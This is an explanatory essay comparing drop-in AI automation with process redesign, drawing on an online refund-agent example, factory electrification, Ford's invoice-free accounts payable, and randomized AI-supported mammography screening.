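# Redesigning work processes around AI instead of adding a human approval step

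## What it means to add AI to a process and to redesign the process

An organization that adopts AI can add it to an existing process, usually with a person to check the output, or it can redesign the process. A process here means the sequence of steps that takes a piece of work, such as a loan application, an X-ray, or a customer's complaint, from start to finish, together with the people responsible for each step. Factory owners faced the same choice with electric motors, and office managers faced it with computers. Organizations now face it with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can do long stretches of office work without help. The choice affects how much an organization gains from the technology, who can notice when the technology goes wrong, and who pays for the damage.

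Suppose an online retailer has a clerk who reads each refund request, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, and pays or refuses. The company then adds an LLM agent that reads the customer's message, looks up the order and the delivery record, compares them with the policy, and drafts a decision with reasons. The clerk must approve or reject the draft before the company pays any money. The queue, the clerk's job title, and the supervisor who takes complaints stay the same.

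The same company could instead let the agent pay small refunds on its own, provided that the company can reverse the payments and the total stays within a spending limit. When a case is doubtful (for example, the photograph shows a different product or the customer keeps reporting lost parcels), the agent would pay nothing and pass the case to a named specialist who has the order history, the time to call the customer and the authority to decide. Every week, an auditor would check a random sample of the refunds the agent paid. Before starting, the company would decide which manager is responsible for the spending limit, whose budget covers wrong payments, and what the software supplier owes under its contract when the agent makes a mistake.

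The clerk-approval version is drop-in automation, which means putting a machine or AI system into an existing process without changing its steps, roles or responsibilities. The spending-limit version is process redesign, which means changing which steps exist, who does them, who is liable and who handles exceptions to suit the new technology. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because clerk approval also changes the clerk's work from working out decisions to checking drafts, which is a different skill. But every request still goes through the same steps to the same clerk, and the same person is responsible for the outcome.

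### Agents, approvals, escalation and liability

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task over several steps by using tools such as databases, email or code. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs human input. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* counts a system as an agent only if the model controls the course of the work, which excludes a chatbot that only recites a refund policy. The guide gives refund approval as an example of work that suits agents, because it involves judgment, exceptions and context that fixed rules capture badly. Those features also make an agent's refund decisions hard to check.

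An approval step is a point where a person must accept an AI system's output before it takes effect. The clerk's click is an approval step, but the weekly audit isn't, because the money has already gone by the time the auditor looks. The audit can reveal a pattern of errors and give the company grounds to correct the agent or lower its limit, but the company can recover a particular payment only if it is reversible. So the company now relies on the reversibility rule and the spending limit, instead of the clerk, to cap what it can lose before a mistake is discovered. The share of work that can be undone varies by trade. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on its models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But nearly half of the actions examined were software engineering, where undoing things is unusually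 easy, and Claude itself classified all the actions.

An escalation path is the set route by which a doubtful or failed case reaches a person with the time, information and authority to deal with it. An instruction to "ask a supervisor" hardly qualifies. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, recommends showing the reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the likely consequences. It also recommends a time limit, after which an unanswered case goes to a second reviewer or a manager, or falls back to a safe default, usually blocking the action. For the refund company, this would mean that a doubtful request does not sit unread, or get paid automatically, while the specialist is on holiday.

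Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm, and neither version of the refund process shifts it onto the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt sought a refund from the airline. Moffatt had asked its chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death and was told that travellers could apply up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already flown. Another page of the same website ruled that out, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information the chatbot had provided. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay C$812.02.

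Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm, according to the law firm Baker Botts. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The company that ran the agent and the company that built it could therefore blame each other, which is one reason to settle liability by contract beforehand. Responsibility within the company is more a matter of discipline than law. When clerks approve refunds, each wrong refund has a clerk's name on it, but under the spending limit no one is named unless the company assigns someone.

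### Why an approval step usually comes first

Most companies start with an arrangement like the clerk's. Gillespie (2026) reported in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* on a July 2026 survey of 518 executives at US companies with an AI policy. At 26% of the companies, people approved every AI action they could feasibly review, and at another 29% they approved most. Another 30% required approval only for high-stakes actions, and 15% required none. The software firm Zapier commissioned the survey and sells approval tools, so the exact shares deserve some caution. But KPMG also reports that 63% of organizations in its figures require human validation of agent outputs, up from 22% in the first quarter of 2025.

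Agent builders describe much the same thing. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. Of the surveyed agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. In the interviews, teams mostly described fitting agents into their existing business processes, with the agent suggesting an action and an expert approving it.

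An approval step is appealing partly because it is quick to add. The software needs only a pause and a button. AWS sells a workflow service that pauses a process until a reviewer responds. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission for each action by default, so its users get an approval step without building anything.

It also keeps an accountable person in place. In *A-SAW* (2026), a scheme for having agents draft software architecture documents, the document names the agent as its author until a practitioner reviews and signs it, which transfers responsibility to the practitioner. *A-SAW* cites an industrial study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues in which practitioners accepted an agent's help precisely when they kept the authority to review, edit and approve all of its output. A refund clerk might well feel the same, and accept a tool that drafts refunds more readily than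 one that issues them.

Nobody needs new authority either, because the clerk could already pay refunds and the agent needs only permission to write a draft. Before the agent can pay refunds itself, somebody has to decide how much it may pay, in which cases and on what evidence, and the finance and legal departments have to agree. Few organizations are ready to make those decisions. Deloitte found that about 80% of those it surveyed lacked mature governance for agents, such as clear boundaries between the decisions an agent may make alone and those that need a person's approval.

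A better reason than convenience for keeping the clerk is that the company does not know at the start how good the agent is. A test suite can check a coding agent's work within minutes, but Pan and colleagues found that most other agents have no such check. A team whose agent prepares requests for insurance approval, for example, learns of errors only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. In the first months, the clerk's corrections may be the refund company's only measure of the agent's error rate. For this reason, OpenAI recommends human intervention early in a deployment, and would keep people overseeing high-risk actions, such as large refunds, until confidence in the agent grows. Clerk approval then serves as a trial period, and the company can use its record to decide where to set the spending limit.

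The plan doesn't require the company to ever end the trial. Its record is also reliable only if the clerk pays attention, because a clerk who has stopped reading the drafts will still produce a high approval rate. The clerk is susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing the evidence against it. AWS warns that sending every action to a reviewer produces rubber-stamp approvals, and Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated permission prompts.

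### Redesign with people still in the process

The management consultant Michael Hammer made the best-known case for redesign well before LLMs. In *Reengineering Work*, Hammer (1990) complained that companies used computers to speed up their existing processes without redesigning them. Hammer wanted managers to ask why each step existed. One example, similar to the refund clerk's, is to ask why a purchase request needs a manager's signature, whether the signature is a control or a decision, and what would happen if the manager saw only requests above $500, or none at all.

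At the refund company, the answers to these questions depend on the refund. Approval adds little for small refunds if the clerk almost never rejects one and the occasional wrong payment costs less than the time spent looking for it. A large or unusual request requires a real decision, and a clerk with a long queue may be the wrong person to make it. The spending-limit version shifts human attention from the small refunds to the unusual ones.

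Hammer's account of Mutual Benefit Life, an American insurer, shows that people can keep a large role in a radically redesigned process, or even gain a larger one. An application for a policy used to pass through as many as 30 steps, five departments and 19 people. It typically took between 5 and 25 days, most of it spent moving between departments. The company abolished the old job definitions and put a case manager in charge of each application from receipt to policy, where previously no one person had been. Case managers used an expert system, which is software that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, and could consult a senior underwriter or a physician in hard cases while keeping control of the application. Average turnaround fell to between 2 and 5 days, and case managers could handle more than twice the former volume of new applications. The company also eliminated 100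 field office positions.

Some teams running LLM agents divide the work in a similar way. Several teams that Pan and colleagues studied had a second model score its confidence in each of the agent's outputs. They sent low-scoring outputs to experts and had people check a random sample of the rest. *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation*, an October 2026 MIT Sloan article by Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan, also describes agents doing substantial parts of a workflow while people increasingly supervise them.

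Removing people from a process does not by itself redesign it. If the refund company dismisses the clerk and lets the agent pay whatever it would have drafted, the process is the same with one step missing. There is no limit on losses, nobody handles the unusual cases that the clerk used to catch, and nobody has decided who is accountable for them. Under Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents, as Baker McKenzie (2026) summarizes it, organizations should both bound the risks upfront and make humans meaningfully accountable, and this company would have done neither.

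### What to compare across cases

Refund desks, hospitals and car plants have little in common, so comparing them requires asking the same questions about each. What changed in the steps of the process, in liability and in the escalation path? What was the result? Does the evidence separate the effect of the redesign from the effect of better technology?

*When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) argues for studying whole workflows because an apparent gain in productivity can be work that has moved elsewhere. If the refund agent closes requests in seconds but wrongly refuses some of them, some of those customers will call, and the call center's staff will spend hours helping them. A fair measure of the agent's results includes those hours and the customers who gave up.

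The effects of redesign and technology are harder to separate, because organizations tend to change both at once. Mutual Benefit Life gave its staff an expert system and a new job in the same reform, so how much each contributed cannot be determined from the before-and-after figures. The refund company could test this by randomly assigning requests to four arrangements: the old software or the new agent, each under the old process and under the redesigned one. Comparing the two processes with the same software isolates the effect of the redesign. All four arrangements are necessary because the effect of the redesign may depend on the software, and vice versa. A spending limit does little good if the agent cannot tell a doubtful case from a plain one, and even a very good agent may bring the company almost no benefit if every draft still waits for the clerk.

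Few people run such a test, and much of the enthusiasm for redesign is based on weaker evidence. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) argues that workflows built around AI from the ground up will bring far larger gains, and cites the history of electrification as precedent. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found that the small group of companies profiting most from AI redesign their workflows instead of inserting AI into existing ones. Those companies also have more committed leadership and pursue growth as well as savings, and any of these differences could explain their profits.

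Claims for lighter oversight need the same scrutiny. Gillespie writes that companies that approve every feasible action get no better output than those that step in only when the stakes are high, but the published results don't measure output quality at either kind of company. Comparisons with the old process are often missing too. In Pan and colleagues' survey, only 39% of deployed systems had been compared with the software or people that did the work before, and the builders of 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. The old process was often a mix of human procedures, aging software and shared documents, so no single component could be compared with the agent.

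## Factory electrification and Ford's accounts payable

People who want to redesign work around AI often cite the electrification of American factories as a precedent. Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, by which time many owners had rebuilt their plants around the motor. Ford's accounts payable department, which Hammer made famous in 1990, is a similar example from office work. In both cases, it is harder to establish what caused the gains than what changed.

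### From line shafts to a motor on each machine

Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) reconstructed how factories electrified, using accounts by engineers and factory owners who lived through it. In a steam-driven factory, one engine turned a line shaft, an iron or steel bar about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts carried power through holes in the ceiling to the floors above. On each floor, more belts connected the line shaft to shorter countershafts, and the countershafts to the machines. To start a machine, a worker used a lever to shift its belt from a pulley that spun freely to one that drove the machine.

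The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a line shaft broke down, a whole room or even the whole factory stopped. Workers also spent a lot of time filling drip oilers, of which a large plant often had thousands, and shortening belts that had stretched.

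The first large motors changed almost none of this. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the owners put motors in the basement near the engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. This drop-in automation was useful. The mill could draw cheap power from a dam upriver. Small workshops often found electricity cheaper than a small steam engine, and printers and clothing makers valued its cleanliness and steady speed. One Maine shoe factory kept its motor-driven line shafts until 1962.

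Under group drive, factory owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter line shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, an early example, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 shops. Managers could switch off the motor in an idle shop, and a breakdown stopped only one group of machines. Because short shafts could point in any direction, new factories could take new shapes. The Keating Wheel Company built one in 1897 with shops in six wings, which would have been hard to drive by belt from a shaft in the main building.

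Within each group, though, the machines still stood along a shaft that needed oiling. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but this barely lowered costs because fuel for generating electricity was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production. In many older plants the change was smaller still. Owners often just added motors to their existing equipment (David and Wright, 2003, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*).

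Unit drive gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. It usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive, because each motor had to be sized for its machine's heaviest load, while a shared motor had to handle only the group's average load plus a margin. The total motor capacity for unit drive was often five to seven times that for group drive.

In return, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials needed less carrying between operations. Cranes could travel overhead where shafts had been, and workers could take portable power tools to a large workpiece instead of moving it to a machine. Workers no longer had to oil shafts or adjust belts. Factories could be lighter, single-story buildings, since the roof no longer had to support the shafting. A failed motor stopped only one machine, and owners could alter one department without shutting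 down the whole plant.

Manufacturers came to care much more about these benefits than about power bills. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, claimed he would have installed electric drive even if it needed several times as much power as shafts and belts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The manufacturers had estimated these gains themselves, so the reports are better evidence of why owners switched than of how much they gained.

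### The long delay and the surge of the 1920s

The economic historian Paul David drew economists' attention to the delay in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer". According to History News Network, David began by noting that light bulbs were available by 1879 and that New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. By Devine's figures, electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, about 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. David and Wright give nearly the same shares for 1919 and 1929.

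These figures include every kind of electric drive, even motors that turned old line shafts. Nobody collected comprehensive data on unit drive. Devine infers that it became the most common kind only after the First World War. He bases this partly on debates in engineering journals and partly on the design of machine tools, which few makers had built with motors in mind. In 1926, a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many uses.

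According to David and Wright, adoption was slow largely because it did not pay owners to replace factories that still worked. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper in real terms only from about 1914 to 1917, as large central power plants and regional networks spread. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms the chance to build new plants designed for unit drive.

Productivity growth then rose sharply across most of American manufacturing. David and Wright measure total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labor and capital. It had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. According to the indexes that Devine reproduces, factories produced 64 percent more in 1929 than in 1919 with about 5 percent fewer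 hours of work.

Electrification clearly contributed to this. During the 1920s, capital became more productive in the industries that electrified more, and the correlation grew stronger over the decade. But David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation, because the labor market changed at the same time. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and fewer workers left their jobs. Steady, experienced workers were worth more in an electrified plant because it was vulnerable to disruption. David and Wright think the changes in technology and the labor market reinforced each other.

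In the same years, Ford's assembly-line methods also spread through industry, as did machinery for moving materials. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* also notes the historian Alfred Chandler's observation that the surge came as large companies run by salaried managers were maturing.

British factories had electrified about as fully as American ones by the end of the 1930s, and the capital needed per unit of output also fell in every British manufacturing group. But total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937, much less than in America. Britain had lost export markets and had an overvalued currency. David and Wright also suggest that American managers had more experience adapting to high wages, and that American high schools supplied workers who could readily learn new routines,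 while Britain's apprenticeships declined without a replacement.

A study of Japanese cotton spinning, based on 1938 data, comes closer to isolating the effect of unit drive. It found that switching from group drive raised output per spindle and cut power use by 7 to 8 percent. But the study covered only one grade of yarn, and David and Wright describe the direct evidence on productivity in Japan as quite limited.

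### What the analogy supports

David and Wright were writing about computers, which by then had spread widely without an obvious effect on productivity. They thought electrification was a good reason not to give up on computers too early. The delay fits what economists now call the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity stalls or falls while firms reorganize around a new technology, then rises. But David and Wright were skeptical of using electrification to predict that a surge must come, let alone when, because the outcome would depend on private investment and public policy decisions that had not yet been made.

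The same caution applies to the argument for AI-centered workflows in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*. The precedent makes large gains plausible, because owners who left the shafts in place missed out on a better layout, but it does not show how large the gains from AI will be. The forty-year delay is no guide to timing either. Britain caught up quickly once its national grid was under construction, because it could copy methods that American firms had worked out by trial and error. In addition, the biggest obstacle in the factories was the value of buildings and machinery that still worked. An office that adopts an LLM agent has less to scrap, although it still has to retrain people and rewrite contracts.

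### How Ford stopped matching invoices

New buildings and closed borders do not complicate Ford's case. In the early 1980s, more than 500 people worked in the company's North American accounts payable department. In Hammer's account, the purchasing department sent a supplier an order and gave accounts payable a copy. When the goods arrived, the staff who received them sent accounts payable a receiving document. The supplier sent an invoice. A clerk matched 14 items of data across the three documents and paid if they agreed. If they didn't, the clerk held up the payment and investigated. The department spent most of its time on these mismatches.

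Ford's managers expected that tidying up the process and installing new computers would cut the staff by about 20 percent, to 400. Then they looked at Mazda, where five people did the same job. After adjusting for Mazda's smaller size, Ford calculated that its department was five times as big as it should be, which implies a target of about 100 people. Faster matching could not cut the staff that much, so Ford set out to prevent the mismatches.

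In the new process, a buyer enters each order in a shared database and sends nothing to accounts payable. When a delivery arrives, a clerk at the receiving dock looks it up in the database. If it matches an outstanding order, the clerk accepts the goods and records their arrival. Otherwise, the clerk sends them back. The computer then matches the part number, unit of measure and supplier code between the order and the receipt, and prints a check for accounts payable to mail. Ford asked its suppliers to stop sending invoices.

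Ford eliminated the clerk's comparison of the three documents before payment. The main human check now happens at the dock, before Ford accepts the goods, when refusing them is still easy. Nobody has to approve an ordinary payment afterwards. If Ford had only automated the old matching, someone would still have had to sort out the mismatches.

The work of ensuring accuracy moved to dock clerks, buyers and suppliers. Dock clerks had to learn to use computer terminals and decide whether to accept a delivery. Buyers became responsible for the accuracy of their orders, including where to send the check. Suppliers had to reorganize their bookkeeping, and at least one kept printing invoices, threw them away, and compared Ford's payments with the unsent invoices. Hammer concludes that changing accounts payable alone was futile, so Ford had to redesign purchasing and receiving as well.

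The new process also has a weakness that Hammer does not discuss. An invoice is a separate record made by someone outside the company, so a disagreement between it and the order can expose a buyer's mistake. Without the invoice, some errors would no longer show up as disagreements. Hammer writes that Ford's financial information became more accurate because its financial and physical records no longer disagreed, but he gives no figures for wrong payments before and after the change, which are needed to check this.

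Hammer claims the well-known 75 percent cut in staff only for the places where Ford had introduced the new process. Heaton, in *The Reengineering Is Coming*, presents it as a fall from 500 people to 125, as if it covered the whole department. The 20 percent cut that people compare it with was management's forecast, not the result of a trial. Still, the gap is wide, because the department had spent most of its time on mismatches and the new process prevented most of them. *How Mobil shed the paper‐work hassle* describes a similar later case at Mobil Oil Australia, which largely eliminated invoices well after it had installed SAP, a standard business software system, so the software had evidently not removed them by itself.

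Hammer called reengineering an "all-or-nothing proposition" that companies could not carry out in small, cautious steps. But Pruijt (1998), in *Multiple personalities*, points out that Ford made its change under the label of total quality management, an approach associated with continuous improvement and with giving workers some control. Hammer and his co-author James Champy relabeled it as reengineering afterwards. The case is therefore good evidence for changing the process, but much weaker evidence for Hammer and Champy's method of changing it.

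### The record of reengineering

Hammer and Champy's 1993 book *Reengineering the Corporation* made the idea fashionable. Balachandran, in *Business Process Reengineering*, cites a 1994 survey in which 69 percent of US companies had a reengineering initiative. That survey came from Champy's consulting firm, CSC Index, which sold reengineering, but a 1996 survey by the pollster Louis Harris & Associates found nearly as many, 60 percent.

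Many of these programs disappointed, although the commonly cited failure rate is very unreliable. It comes from Hammer and Champy's 1993 book, which gave an "unscientific estimate" that as many as 50 to 70 percent of organizations did not achieve the dramatic results they intended. By this definition, a company that aimed to cut its costs by three-quarters but cut them by only a third would count as a failure. In 1994 the article *Business Process Re‐engineering* stated a failure rate of "over 50 per cent" as fact. According to StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?*, Hammer complained in 1995 that people had distorted the estimate, and wrote that reengineering had no inherent rate of success or failure.

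People kept citing the number anyway and applied it to organizational change of every kind, though nobody seems to know the true rate. Hughes, in *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?*, examined five publications that gave a 70 percent failure rate and found no valid and reliable evidence behind it. Hughes (2022), in *Reflections*, recounts that a journal editorial later cited that paper to support the claim that most change fails. In strategy+business' *Revisiting Reengineering*, Art Kleiner goes further and writes that unnamed studies from the early 1990s "established" that at least 70 percent of initiatives made things worse. Heaton repeats this and cites only Kleiner.

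The evidence about what went wrong is better, and much of it comes from the people who had promoted reengineering. Beginning in 1995, Hammer, Champy and Thomas Davenport, the third founder of the movement, publicly admitted that they had forgotten about people. Hammer told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had been "insufficiently appreciative of the human dimension".

Layoffs were the most visible part of this. Executives wanted measurable results, and staff cuts were the easiest to count. Davenport told strategy+business that the telephone company Pacific Bell announced 10,000 layoffs through reengineering when its designs were still far from showing how many people the work would need. Hammer and Champy maintained that reengineering was not downsizing, but Pruijt notes how much downsizing their model cases contained. In one, the telephone company Bell Atlantic planned to cut the labor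 cost of a process by 93 percent.

Companies also tended to leave the people who did the work out of the redesign. Consultants and information technologists often designed the new process, and they could easily miss what made the old one valuable. Pruijt gives the example of UPS, which sped up its deliveries and supervised its drivers more closely, then found that customers cared less about prompt delivery than about talking to the drivers about UPS's services. UPS later hired more drivers, gave them more time and relaxed the supervision. Heaton makes a similar criticism, but works for the Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes gradual improvement by the workers themselves.

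Hammer, a former computer science professor, knew that programmers expect to spend half their time finding and removing errors, and he occasionally advised companies to revisit their plans and fix problems. But Kleiner complains that a company that believes in all-or-nothing change has little time to correct a design that fails in practice, and that its managers are under pressure to pretend the errors do not exist. The refund company from the earlier example would run the same risk if it gave its agent the whole queue on the first day and dismissed the clerks who could take the work back.

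Davenport still favors redesign, and in 2026 applied the lesson to AI in *Why It's Hard to Redesign Work Processes with AI*, which argues that designing a new process is much easier than putting it into practice. Implementing a large process can take many months and many millions of dollars. People need new skills and systems, and have to change how they work. Some companies in the 1990s skipped this work, laid people off and called it reengineering. Davenport sees companies doing the same today in the name of AI.

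## Breast cancer screening: from a second opinion to a new division of reading

Breast cancer screening offers stronger evidence than the electrified factories or Ford's accounts payable department, because neither of those cases had a control group. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read either the old way or through a process redesigned around AI. Screening programs invite women for a mammogram every year or two and recall them for further tests if radiologists see something suspicious. In the Swedish program, the old way of reading found cancer in about 5 of every 1,000 women, so radiologists spent most of their time looking at normal images.

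### Computer-aided detection in the United States

American clinics added software to their existing process long before the Swedish trial. Computer-aided detection (CAD) gave a second opinion by marking suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist decided whether each one needed follow-up. This was drop-in automation, since the radiologist still read every image and made every decision.

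The Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) in 1998, but by 2001 American radiologists were using it for less than 5 percent of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2008 radiologists used CAD for 74 percent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, and puts its cost at more than $400 million a year. Medicare's extra payment for CAD was about $20 per mammogram in 2007, according to California Healthline's *Study*, and $7 by 2015, according to AuntMinnie's *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD*.

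The spending on CAD did not measurably improve screening. In 2007 Fenton, Taplin and Carney published a study of 43 facilities, seven of which used CAD. It covered 429,345 mammograms, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* (2007). Radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before their facilities introduced CAD and 4.20 afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. They also ordered more biopsies with CAD. On a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, facilities scored 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it.

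Those mammograms were mostly on film, and many of the radiologists were new to the software. Lehman and colleagues therefore examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists caught, was 85.3 percent with CAD and 87.3 percent without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared, was 91.6 percent with CAD and 91.4 percent without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without CAD. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference.

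One reason may be the time and skill a person needs to judge whether an AI output is right. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, on the most optimistic view, CAD would reveal one missed cancer in every 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. Automation bias may also have done some harm. In an earlier experiment, radiologists were less likely to call certain visible lesions abnormal if the software had not marked them. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3 percent with it and 89.6 percent without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about that result because it comes from a subgroup. Neither study was randomized, so differences between clinics could also have affected the comparisons.

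### How the MASAI trial divided the reading

In European screening programs, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A meta-analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. But it takes nearly twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that needed a second reader.

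MASAI ran at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. After a woman had her mammogram, the hospital's computer system randomly assigned it to the AI group or to ordinary double reading. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored the risk of cancer from 1 to 10, on a scale meant to give each score to about a tenth of mammograms. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. In the trial, 7.2 percent scored 10.

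For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots. The radiologists were told to read the image without these marks first and then turn them on. They were also told to recall any woman in the riskiest 1 percent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9 percent of the women in this category, so they were not approving whatever the software suggested.

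A radiologist in the trial who was unsure about a case could refer it to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. When the software failed to analyze a mammogram, which happened 342 times, the case went back to ordinary double reading. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Radiologists still made every decision to recall, so the redesign changed the steps and how cases were escalated but left responsibility for diagnosis largely with them. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, described the trial in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) as reorganizing radiologists' work without replacing them.

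More unusually, the radiologists could see the AI's score while they read the mammograms. Some proposed systems hide the score until later to limit automation bias, but Lång and colleagues wanted to use the bias. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on mammograms they knew were low-risk and to miss fewer cancers on those they knew were high-risk.

The scores separated the women well. In an analysis of the first 80,000 women in the trial, Lång and colleagues report that radiologists found cancer in 208 of the 2,875 women in the AI group who scored 10, or about one in 14. They found it in only six of the 30,464 who scored 1 to 7. If radiologists had read every mammogram twice, most of the second readings would have been for women who almost certainly did not have cancer.

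*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) later reported results for all 105,934 women. Radiologists did 44.2 percent fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (61,248 against 109,692), but they found more cancers (338 against 262). The detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, an increase of 29 percent (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 51 percent). Radiologists recalled 83 more women in the AI group, with only seven more false alarms.

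The trial counted readings but did not measure how long they took. Lång and colleagues estimated that, at 50 mammograms an hour, the reduction in readings for the first 80,000 women would have saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work. It is still unknown whether this saving is worth the price of the software.

### What the interval cancers show

Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. This is a particular concern for in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Radiologists found 68 of these in the AI group and 45 in the control group, but the increase did not include the lowest-grade ductal cancers, which are the least likely to become dangerous.

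The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Some are cancers that radiologists missed, and others are new and fast-growing. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group.

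MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new process was not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 20 percent more interval cancers. The rate of interval cancers under the new process was 0.88 times the rate under the old one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The new process met the non-inferiority criterion because the upper end of that interval is below 1.20.

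The result does not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. A press release from *The Lancet*, reprinted in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), however, presents a 12 percent reduction as an established effect. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly describes the difference as nonsignificant. Passing the noninferiority test may still be enough for a program short of radiologists, which could cut reading by 44 percent with reasonable confidence that interval cancers would not rise by more than a fifth.

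Sensitivity was higher in the AI group, at 80.5 percent against 73.8 percent, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93. Counting both kinds, the AI group had 420 cancers and the control group 355. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, about the same number in each should have had cancer at the start. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years without AI. Some may be dangerous cancers that radiologists found early and others may be harmless, but both raise sensitivity, which makes the gain harder to interpret.

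Later screening rounds should help distinguish them. If the AI group's extra cancers were mostly early finds, radiologists should find fewer advanced cancers in those women next time. The AI group already had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues did not test whether chance could explain these differences. The trial also used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced.

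### Why AI predictions did not help chest radiologists

MASAI measured a whole process, so it cannot show how well individual radiologists used the AI's opinion. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied this directly, using chest X-rays instead of mammograms. In the study, 227 professional radiologists diagnosed past patients drawn from 324 records at Stanford's healthcare system. They saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

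The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, and they moved their own estimates closer to its predictions. But on average they were no more accurate with the AI than without it, because its predictions made them more accurate when it was confident that a disease was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain. They also took about 4 percent longer with the AI. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make them more accurate.

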